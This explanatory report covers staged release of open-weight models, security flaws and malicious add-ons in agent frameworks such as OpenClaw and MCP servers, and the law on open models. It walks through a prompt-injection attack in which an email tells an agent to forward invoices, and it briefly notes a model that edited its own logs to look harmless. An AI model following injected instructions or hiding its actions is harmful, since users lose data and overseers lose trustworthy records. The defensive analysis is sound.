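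The 11-day delay before the weights came out was long enough for a preliminary test, but safety doesn't seem to have been the reason for it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says the company was using the time to settle technical details with hosting partners and open-source maintainers. The company had also announced the weights' release date at launch. With K3.1 Pro, the delay was 12 days, and the British institute published its results 34 days after the weights came out. A staged release works as a safeguard only if the developer waits for the results and is willing to cancel the release of the weights.

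Ordinary users of a hosted model can't retrain it freely, so the first stage reveals little about what attackers could do with the weights. Vetted researchers can fill this gap if the developer lets them fine-tune the model and study its internal calculations. Doing this on the developer's machines makes a leak less likely than sending researchers copies of the weights, as Meta did with the first Llama model. The developer might favour friendly researchers, so it would be better if an outside body chose them and they were free to publish without the developer's approval.

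Maiwald and colleagues mention a way to serve trusted users and the public from one training run. The developer trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small group of parameters, then removes them from the public version. A vaccine laboratory could apply for the complete version. Someone would still have to check who the users are, and the complete weights would be a target for theft.

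Delaying a model's publication helps most if someone uses the time, as when trusted defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws. If the model goes unused during the delay, the main benefit is that attackers have to wait.

A developer can publish a smaller model and keep its largest one on its own servers. This protects against misuse that requires capabilities the smaller model lacks, but more people, including criminals, can afford to run a smaller model. The protection is also temporary, because small models keep improving.

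After publication, the developer can track which altered versions people share, ask hosting sites to remove those made for harm, and warn defenders about new forms of misuse, but none of these steps affects private copies. Casper and colleagues include tools for tracing models among their main research needs.

### What the safeguards cost

| Measure | What lasts after publication | Usefulness | Openness | Outside scrutiny |
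|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Nothing, if the user leaves them out | They block some harmless requests | Little cost | Outsiders may not know what a hosted filter blocks |
| Data filtering | Gaps in knowledge, until someone fills them | Weaker at related legitimate work | The developer may withhold the removed data | Hard to check what the filter missed |
| Tamper-resistant training | Some extra work for attackers | Weaker in neighbouring subjects | Harder to adapt in the suppressed subject | Harder to study the suppressed ability |
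| Worst-case testing | Knowledge of the risk | A later release | Small developers may be unable to afford it | Better, if the developer publishes the results |
| Staged or vetted access | Lessons from the first users | Most people wait for the full version | The developer decides who gets in first | Earlier, but often by invitation |
| Delayed publication | Flaws that defenders fixed in time | Users make do with older models | The weights stay private for longer | Researchers study out-of-date models |
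| A smaller model | The limits of the smaller model | Weaker at difficult tasks | The best model stays closed | Findings may not apply to the larger model |

Filtering conflicts with open data. To check a filter properly, outsiders would need to see what it removed, but an attacker would use the same documents to undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the removed text. That is a sensible compromise, and other developers could at least report how much they removed and how. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit this information.

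### A decision procedure

A company under pressure to launch can usually find a reason why its model is safe enough, so it should publish its limits before it sees the results. The procedure below combines OpenAI's two questions with a fixed upper limit. The numbers are invented, and the limits are stricter for biology because a biological attack could kill far more people.

1. For each dangerous subject, choose a set of tasks that an attacker would need to carry out.
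2. Test the worst version of the model, with refusals removed, special training, good tools and relevant text in the prompt. Add the margin of error to the score.
3. Test the best existing open model in the same way.
4. If the new model scores below the lower limit, the subject is no obstacle to release. If it scores above the upper limit, keep the weights private.
5. Between the limits, publish only if the lead over the best open model is small enough. Otherwise delay the release or change the model, then test again.
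6. Publish only if the model passes in every subject, because a good result in one doesn't make another safer.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 20% | 30% |
| Upper limit | 40% | 80% |
| Largest lead allowed | None | 5 points |
| New model, with margin of error | 14% | 65% |
| Best existing open model | 18% | 52% |

This model passes in biology. In hacking it falls between the limits, but its lead of 13 points is too large, so the developer can't publish it yet. The developer removes security material from the later stages of training and tests again. Its hacking score falls to 59%, which still leaves a lead of 7 points. A smaller version scores 48% in hacking and 9% in biology, so the developer publishes that one immediately.

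The developer offers the larger, filtered model over a network, watches for misuse, and gives maintainers of important software early access so they can look for flaws in their code. Three months later it repeats the tests. Better attack tools have raised the filtered model's hacking score to 66%, but a rival has published an open model that scores 64%. The filtered model's lead is now 2 points, and its biology score is still below the lower limit, so the developer can publish the weights.

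The weakness of this procedure is that a rival's careless release can make the next release acceptable. The upper limit stops this at 80%, but it is hardest to follow once a rival has exceeded it. If a rival has already published a model that scores 85%, a developer who holds back a similar one loses customers and prevents little additional harm. An upper limit therefore protects people only if all the leading developers keep to it.

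## Safety of open agent frameworks

A language model only produces text. An agent framework is software that turns this text into actions by letting the model keep notes, use tools and operate other programs. This makes the model much more useful, but if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it, its actions can affect a person's files, accounts and money.

### The parts of a framework

| Part | What it does | Who usually chooses or supplies it |
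|---|---|---|
| Model connection | Sends text to a model and receives the answer | The user |
| Instructions | Tell the model its role, goals and limits | The framework's developers and the user |
| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier tasks | The agent itself |
| Tools | Read mail, change files, run commands | The framework's developers or makers of add-ons |
| Permissions | Determine which tools may run and when the agent must ask first | The user, often by keeping the default settings |
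| Execution environment | The computer, or closed-off part of one, where the actions happen | The user |
| Add-ons | Bring in new instructions and tools | Often strangers |

The best-known open framework of 2026 is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computer or in the cloud and message through chat apps. It came out in November 2025, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). Its add-ons, called skills, are mostly plain-language instructions, and people share them on ClawHub, a public registry.

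### One email and one appointment

Suppose a user asks an agent to check the day's mail and move tomorrow's meeting if Sam has asked for a different time.

1. **The framework assembles a prompt.** It combines the request with the standing instructions, saved notes and descriptions of the tools. Text from add-ons goes in as well, so a bad add-on can influence the model before the task has begun.
2. **The model asks to use the mail tool, and the framework runs it.** The task requires only reading. If the agent's login also lets it send and delete mail, it has more permission than it needs.
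3. **The new emails go into the prompt.** Sam's is harmless, but a stranger's contains a sentence telling the agent to forward the user's invoices. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.
4. **The model asks to change the calendar.** The framework checks its permissions, perhaps asks the user, and makes the change. If the stranger's sentence worked, the model also asks to send the invoices.
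5. **The agent saves a note.** Hostile text that gets into the memory can affect other tasks weeks later.

Prompt injection works because the model receives commands and data as one text and can't reliably tell them apart. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces several kinds of flaw to this design, in which agents trust tool descriptions and retrieved documents. But the theft in the example also requires a way to send the invoices out. An agent that can't send mail might still move the meeting to the wrong day, but it couldn't send the invoices unless the calendar tool lets it attach files to an invitation.

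### How releasing a framework differs from releasing weights

A faulty framework is easier to repair than a dangerous model, because a programmer can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, and anyone can check the change. But old copies keep running until their owners update them, and nobody has a complete list of the owners.

A framework can add abilities to any model, including one whose weights a developer published a year earlier. This is one reason safety tests done at release go out of date.

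Default settings matter more for a framework than for weights, because thousands of people install a framework without changing its settings. AISLE, a security company that looks for flaws in OpenClaw, cites a count of more than 42,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet could reach. Default settings left 93% of them, or about 39,000, open to attack. The count doesn't show how many were attacked. In January 2026 OpenClaw changed its default so that the owner has to approve a new contact before the agent will deal with them, but people who never update don't get this change.

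Langflow, an open framework for building agents, logged visitors in automatically unless the owner turned this setting off, so a stranger could get full administrator access. An earlier fix shortened how long that access lasted but kept the default, so strangers could still get in. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that IBM's October 2026 bulletin covers every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8.

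### OpenClaw's flaws and repairs

OpenClaw's most serious early flaw let a malicious web page take control of an agent when its owner visited the page. The attacker could then turn off the safety controls and run commands on the owner's computer, even if the agent accepted connections only from that computer. All versions before 2026.1.29 had the flaw. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the fix came out in late January, a few days before the public announcement, and there was no confirmed widespread exploitation.

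OpenClaw received 1,309 reports of security flaws between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. It published 535 as real flaws and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw, it published only 14. The project decides for itself which reports are valid, and it excludes behaviour that its written trust model defines as expected, such as an agent running commands. Some outsiders would define validity differently, but even by the project's own count, it had nearly five real flaws a day.

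An outside audit later in the year found fewer problems. The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: 2 high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). OpenClaw fixed the actionable ones in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. Several involved permissions in long tasks. For example, an agent might check at the start that it may use the calendar, then keep using it after the user has withdrawn permission. The remedy is to check again before each action.

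### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a skill, and one of the most downloaded skills lets agents find and install others by themselves, as *VeriGrey* (2026) points out. Criminals exploited this almost immediately. In February 2026 the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign (Underhill, 2026, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*). Another company, Antiy, counted 1,184 (SC Media, *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*). Many of the malicious skills contained instructions for the agent or its owner to install a supposedly necessary program, which stole passwords or other data.

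ClawHub removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns and began scanning new ones. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five unblocked malicious skills between February and May. Two installed programs that stole data, and a third was too large for the scanners to process properly. The other two made money from users in ways that malware scanners aren't designed to detect. One posed as a financial adviser and recommended products through links that paid its publisher. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency for a scheme to push up the price of a token. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. The fall from hundreds to five is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the scanning works, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined.

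Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested the scanners in *After the Party*. Two people with security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and marked those with a problem that a person should look into. The table gives the results, weighted to represent a pool of 276 skills.

| Scanner | Problem skills it flagged | Its warnings that reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
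| Static analysis (fixed rules) | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal (many antivirus programs) | 25% | 51% |

Reviewers also found problems in about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VirusTotal, which looks for malware, because the reviewers also marked privacy and financial concerns. The pool contained only skills unchanged since March, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. Still, a "pass" from these scanners is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

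ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days, and at least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them. Checking the flagged skills by hand would take about 4,000 hours, at ten minutes each. Users aren't doing this checking either, since 78% of skills have no stars or comments. OpenClaw's team also had to deal with about 460 appeals in one month from authors whose skills the scanners had wrongly marked as suspicious.

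Xiong and Zhang also found signs of powerful abilities, such as running commands or using the network, in 85% of the skills they could read. This figure doesn't measure how many skills are dangerous, because the test looked only for telltale words and patterns in the text, and harmless skills can need these abilities too. A calendar skill, for example, has to use the network.

### Connectors that use the Model Context Protocol

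Many frameworks connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in 2024. An MCP server is a program that makes the functions of a service, such as a calendar, available to the agent as tools. The server may run on the user's machine or on someone else's.

The most common serious problem is a server that accepts requests from anyone. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and found signs of a serious weakness in 11.1%. After checking a sample by hand and correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated the true figure at about 7.6%, or roughly 1,100 servers. Most of these weaknesses involved unprotected network access, usually because developers had kept insecure settings from a template. The scanner found no tool descriptions with hidden commands for the model, although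 it would have missed disguised ones. Developer carelessness therefore seems a bigger problem in this registry than deliberate attacks, unlike in the early months of ClawHub.

Padilla tested 414 live Model Context Protocol servers in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities to report. Of these servers, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a standard way to control access. That figure overstates the risk, because a server that only looks up public documents may not need a login, though one that can read a company's database does. A new version of the protocol, dated 28 July, requires OAuth 2.1, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). But it also leaves more of the security work to developers. For instance, the agent's side now stores information about a task in progress, and an attacker could tamper with that information if the server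 doesn't check it.

Developers and security researchers disagree about who should fix another weakness. Anthropic's official kits start a local server by running whatever command is in the settings, so an application that lets outsiders change those settings also lets them run commands. In April 2026 OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. Anthropic declined to change the design, saying the behaviour was expected and developers were responsible for checking the input. OX Security, which sells protection against such flaws, wants the kits to run only approved commands.

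Anthropic's position is reasonable up to a point, because this feature is meant to start programs. But so many projects make the same mistake that a safer kit would probably prevent more harm than a warning. It wouldn't be a complete solution, since one of the ten flaws on OX's list was a way around a project's own list of approved commands. The list shows patches for only three of the ten.

When each project makes its own repairs, people also end up fixing the same flaw many times. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations separately repaired servers that an attacker could have used to reach addresses on an internal network. A central fix isn't always enough either. In October the official TypeScript kit received fixes for five flaws, one of which could send one user's answers to another. Three of the fixes don't work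 until developers install the update and also change their own code or settings, according to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026).

### Permissions and isolation

Narrow permissions are the most dependable protection because they work even when the model has been fooled. In the email example, a login that can only read mail stops the model from emailing the invoices. But permissions add up. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) found 90,200 tools on 10,121 MCP servers, about nine per server, so a user who connects five servers may give the model 45 tools. Few people will review that many, so the framework should start with most tools off.

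Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that contains only the files and connections it needs. OpenClaw 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code in August 2026 but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). In ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), a tester ran a later version in October, using a small Qwen model with the sandbox off. The agent refused one request to create a file outside its folder, but it read, changed and deleted other files there. This is one person's test, but it illustrates why a model's refusal can't replace a sandbox.

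OpenClaw's makers complain that critics test it in unrealistic conditions. In February, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused serious failures, but they had turned off the guardrails and given the agents broad access without a sandbox. The complaint is fair about the guardrails but weaker about the sandbox, since most users who keep the default settings don't have one either.

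A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing what it's allowed to use. For example, an agent that may send email from inside the sandbox can still send invoices to someone who shouldn't have them.

### Asking the user first

The framework can also ask the user for approval before it acts. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP. Only 37.2% had a step that holds a tool back until the user approves it, while 77.2% let users turn servers or tools on and off. The study does not show how many attacks these controls stop or how many users leave them on.

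If an agent asked for approval before every action, people would soon click "yes" without reading. At 200 actions a day and 10 seconds per approval, a user would spend 33 minutes a day approving them. If only 5 of those actions were consequential, approving just those would take less than a minute. An agent should wait for approval before sending files to a new address, spending money, deleting data or installing an add-on. It needn't wait before moving the user's own appointment, which is easy to undo. The approval request also has to show the actual address and files, because a model that has been tricked may summarize them wrongly.

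### Add-ons that change after approval

In March 2026 OpenClaw installed skills without any integrity check, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). Digital signatures would let it detect a swapped file, but they wouldn't have stopped the criminals on ClawHub, who published their skills under their own accounts.

Review before publication has a similar limit. OX Security submitted a test add-on to 11 MCP registries, and 9 accepted it. Even a careful reviewer couldn't have seen everything the fake financial adviser would recommend, because it fetched its links from a website each time it ran, and the publisher could change those links at any time.

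Servers also change. Of the 8,900 in Kraishan's census with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination without changing their name. Most of these changes involved the description and may have been harmless rewording. But 370 servers had moved to a different internet host, most of them probably because they switched hosting companies, and the protocol doesn't notify existing users of such moves. Kraishan recommends that applications store the host and exact version a user approved, and request approval again if either changes. This takes little effort, but it can't detect a server whose behaviour changes while its address stays the same.

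### Logs and responsible people

Logging is the most common control in Majeed and colleagues' sample, where 90.8% of applications record at least part of what their tools do. A log doesn't prevent harm, but it can show afterwards which email misled the agent and what the agent sent. Logs should be stored where the agent can't edit them, since the model in the AISI incident altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Logs can also leak passwords and private mail. OpenClaw now stores a reference in place of each password to keep the real one out of the logs.

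Someone also has to be accountable for what an agent does. Nearly every skill on ClawHub has a named owner, but the owner is just an account, and a banned publisher can open another. The operator of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer was also anonymous. A registry could require proof of identity only for skills that run commands or handle money. This would not affect most hobbyists, but it would deter some honest developers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

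Responsibility is also unclear when several people share one agent. OpenClaw's makers say they built it for "one trusted person per agent", because everyone who can give an agent orders shares its access. Version 2.0 nevertheless added sessions that several people can share. A company that uses shared sessions should give each team its own agent and logins, so that nobody can open the payroll files by messaging the marketing team's agent.

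### Open code without a central operator

OpenClaw's makers argue that being open made it safer faster, and the evidence partly supports them. AISLE accounts for about a fifth of OpenClaw's security notices, and outsiders could find flaws more easily because they could read the code. Users can also choose another model or remove a feature they don't trust. But an open project still needs people to do the security work. OpenClaw's maintainers, most of whom have other jobs, had to read the 746 invalid reports as well as the real ones. Several large companies now provide staff, money or tools.

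A company that runs a closed agent controls updates and accounts, as the developer of a hosted model does, and it can also block a bad add-on for everyone. OpenClaw's makers can delete a skill from ClawHub, but some of the early malicious skills installed software that kept working after the skill was gone. The makers also can't stop someone from using the framework for crime. However, a closed agent's customers have to trust the company with their mail and can't easily check its code, and one flaw in its service can expose all of them at once.

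An open project could get some of the same protection through its defaults. OpenClaw could install security updates automatically, check each skill against a public list of malicious ones before running it, and turn the sandbox on, while letting owners change all three settings. Criminals would change them immediately, but safer defaults would protect people who never touch the settings, and most of the 39,000 vulnerable installations probably belonged to such people.

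## Legal duties of those who release open models and software

Licences for open-source software and open models usually disclaim responsibility for whatever the software or model does. But a licence only sets terms between a publisher and a user, so it can't cancel a duty that the law imposes or take away the rights of an injured person who never agreed to it.

### Who can prevent what

| Link in the chain | Harm they can best prevent | Whom the law mainly holds responsible |
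|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Dangerous knowledge in the model, a careless release | Developers of very large models |
| Person who fine-tunes | Lost safeguards, new dangerous abilities | Hardly anyone, unless the changes are huge |
| Hosting site | Easy access to versions made for harm | Sites that know about illegal material and leave it up |
| Framework maintainer | Unsafe defaults, unrepaired flaws | Companies that sell the software and, more lightly, organisations that support it |
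| Company that deploys | Use for an unsuitable task, missing human checks | The company, under rules for that use and ordinary liability law |

The original developer has the most control over a model before publishing it and very little afterwards. The company that deploys the model can't remove what the model learned in training, but it knows what the model is for and can switch it off. The biggest gap in the law concerns people who modify a model after its release. Someone who strips a model's safeguards in an afternoon may do more to enable a crime than anyone else who handled the model, yet laws written for large developers rarely apply to them. Ordinary criminal law might apply if they meant to help the criminal.

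The law is more settled for hosting sites. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal files it doesn't know about, but it loses that protection if it learns of them and doesn't act quickly. This rule works for a model built to make sexual images of real people. It is much less useful for a general model that is good at hacking, because publishing one is normally legal.

### The EU's exemption for open models

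The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished applications, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has five duties. An open release removes three of them:

| Duty | Open model | Open model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Waived | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Waived | Applies |
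| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Waived | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | Doesn't apply | Applies |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and how to use it. The licence must let people use, change and share the model. This test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's, because the developer needn't publish the training code or a full description of the data. The developer must still summarise the training data, because open weights don't reveal what data the model was trained on.

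Developers who charge for a model can't use the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also exclude models whose licences allow only research or require large companies to get separate permission. Kimi K3's commercial restrictions would therefore probably disqualify it, whatever its size.

The exemption also ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). The number of operations is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the parameters used count. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion per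 token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold.

A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. If it designates an open model after release, the developer can no longer keep the weights private.

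These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones most duties for high-risk AI systems but does not change the exemption for open models.

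### When fine-tuning creates a new developer

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on the legal duties of a model developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The duties cover only the modification, so the person would summarise the data they added, not the data the original developer used.

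Very few people who fine-tune a model will reach the threshold of a third of its original training compute. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens takes about 1/15,600 of the compute used to train it, and reaching a third would take more than 5 trillion tokens.

The computing threshold spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork from which regulators would learn little. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because attackers have removed safeguards and restored missing knowledge for less than $100. A better rule might keep the threshold and add a narrow duty for anyone who publishes a version designed to assist with weapons or cyberattacks. Prosecutors would still have to find the publisher, who may have used a false name.

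### Stewards, sellers and injured users

The Cyber Resilience Act is the more important European law for agent frameworks and other software. It requires manufacturers to design products securely and to fix flaws throughout a support period. A company that sells code as a product is a manufacturer, even though a volunteer who publishes the same code without making money from it is not. The company also has to check the open components it includes.

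The Act also creates a category between the two, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open software meant for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. Many software foundations qualify. Only a legal entity such as a foundation or company can be a steward, so Lasse Collin, who maintained xz alone and unpaid, would not qualify.

A steward must have a written security policy, help developers handle reports of flaws, and cooperate with regulators. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. Regulators can't fine a steward for breaking these rules. That is lenient, but a fine would often take money from the people who repair the software. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send a first warning about an exploited flaw within 24 hours. Most of the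 Act's other duties begin in December 2027.

It is less clear how the Act treats a file of weights alone, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. The program that runs the weights is software, so if a company sells the two together, the Act covers that product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software such as AI, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove.

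The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product, the company, rather than the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for its defects. This puts the cost on the business that chose the component and can insure against a claim. The exemption is harder to apply to a company like Alibaba, which gives away a model and sells the computing power to run it, because a court could reasonably see the free download as part of the business.

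### American state laws and downloadable weights

The United States has no comparable federal statute. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most powerful models, and that these laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation.

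California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and has no exemption for open models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which clearly includes putting the weights online. Before or when it deploys a model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments.

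SB 53 doesn't require a developer to control copies that other people have downloaded. The framework it requires has to cover the security of unreleased weights, so it doesn't treat publication as theft. The law also doesn't let the state forbid a dangerous release. A company that honestly published an alarming assessment and followed its own weak framework could still put the weights online.

Incident reports will also miss most misuse of downloaded models, because the developer of an open model may never learn that a private copy was involved. This is true whether or not a law requires harm before an event counts as a critical incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally require actual harm, while a federal draft from June 2026 doesn't.

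Revenue limits can favour open developers too. A company that gives its best model away may earn far less than one that sells access to a similar model. It may therefore have lighter duties, even though its release is harder to reverse. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers, whereas the June draft excluded every company with $50 million or less in revenue.

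### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Tests against government safety standards |
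| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Likely effect on open weights | Disclosure, with a power to step in | No publication without permission | No publication if the model fails |

MONITOR would affect open weights most directly, because refusing permission before anyone has downloaded a model is the only remedy that fully works. It would also give officials the most power to delay harmless releases. SAFE would let the commerce secretary block an unacceptably dangerous release. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but criticise its timing, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Moonshot took only about three months to go from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, which is far better at hacking.

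The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in more detail how a law can treat downloads. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, without the formal backing of Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July version. That version would have overridden some state laws, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies as those of California, New York and Illinois. Four of its provisions matter for open models:

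- **Publication counts as deployment.** The bill uses nearly the same definition as California and has no open-source exemption. Sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it doesn't count, which leaves room for private testing.
- **Publishing weights can require a new report.** The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as a possible substantial modification. A company that first offered a model over a network might therefore have to assess it again before publishing the weights.
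- **Outside assessment depends on size.** Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years need a licensed assessor. One with $400 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would need just an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework.
- **Emergency orders cover altered copies.** If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary can suspend its deployment. The order extends to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

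An emergency order would stop the developer from distributing the weights. It would also bind anyone who knows of it and acts together with the developer, which might include a hosting site. The order names altered versions of the model, but it doesn't seem to bind a stranger who downloaded the model earlier and works alone, so private copies would remain.

The bill also leaves unclear whether a developer can argue that its model adds little risk because a rival's open model gives the same answers. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so the rival's model wouldn't count as a source. But another clause counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and the developer could argue that the rival has made it available. Congress would need to decide whether to allow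 this argument, because OpenAI relied partly on a comparison with other open models when it released gpt-oss.

An older proposal, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody and expressly includes open-source release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer who released a model without complying with the bill's testing programme would pay at least $1 million a day. A daily fine makes sense for a service that the developer can switch off, but deleting the original file of published weights doesn't end other people's access, so the law would have to specify when the violation ends.

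Congress is also considering liability. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for those third parties to sue. For open models, the central question is whether a copy that someone else has fine-tuned still counts as the developer's. Few companies will publish weights if they are liable for every fine-tuned copy. But if fine-tuning always ended the developer's liability, a trivial change by a user could excuse a serious fault in the original. A court could instead ask whether the original model would have caused the same harm.

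The sponsors of SAFE haven't finished drafting it, so they still have time to address altered copies explicitly. Representative Don Beyer invites comments on the text in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### China's rules for public services

China's binding rules mostly regulate the services companies offer, not the publication of model weights. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

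A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots, needs a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator. A company that only connects its application to a model that has already been through this process can usually complete a shorter registration with local authorities instead.

The technical document for the assessment, TC260-003 of 2024, set numerical tests. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also use at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. The tests cover political content, discrimination, privacy and accuracy, among other subjects, but they weren't designed to measure whether a model could help someone break into a network or make a weapon. A national standard replaced TC260-003 in November 2025.

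A developer that only put weights online might therefore not have to file anything, although large Chinese developers usually run a public chatbot as well. Filing that chatbot doesn't make the downloadable version safe, because a user can remove its refusals. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave the labels out.

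China has strict rules for what the public sees but comparatively weak ones for what an expert can download. This approach fits its policy of promoting open models but does little about misuse abroad.

### A university, a company and a patient

Suppose a European university takes a new open-weight model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of medical text and publishes the result for free. A company builds the fine-tuned model into software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and sells the software to hospitals. The software gives low priority to a patient having a heart attack, and the delay causes lasting injury.

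**In the EU**, the original model is above the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer must test it, reduce serious risks and give the company documentation. The university used far too little computing power to count as a model developer. The company has the heaviest duties because emergency triage is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Once the postponed rules apply, it must manage risks, check its data, keep records and design the software so that staff can overrule it. The hospital must assign trained people to supervise the software.

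The patient can claim compensation from the company without proving that it was careless. The university is exempt from the directive if it published the model outside commercial activity, but it might lose that exemption if it charged the company for support. A claim against the original developer would be harder because the patient would have to show that the developer supplied its model commercially and that the model was defective.

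If the original model had been as small as DeepSeek-V3 and fully open, its developer wouldn't have had to give the company any documents. The company would still have needed the information to make its software safe, so it would have had to run the missing tests itself or choose another model. The exemption therefore moves some of the work from the developers of open models to the companies that build on them.

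**In California**, SB 53 wouldn't apply to anyone in this case, because the same model is below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The patient would rely on ordinary law about negligence, defective products and medical care. If the original model had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, its developer would have had to publish a report. The university still wouldn't count as a frontier developer, because SB 53's threshold is based on the computing a person has used themselves. The July version of FRONTIER is less clear, because it counts the original training run and later fine-tuning together. If a regulator read it broadly, a university could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so the final law should explicitly exclude small modifications.

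**In China**, software that only hospital staff use would probably fall outside the generative AI measures, though medical rules would still apply. If the company offered patients a public chatbot, it would probably have to file or register the service. The university could publish its model without filing if it offered no public service.

### Duties that end at the download

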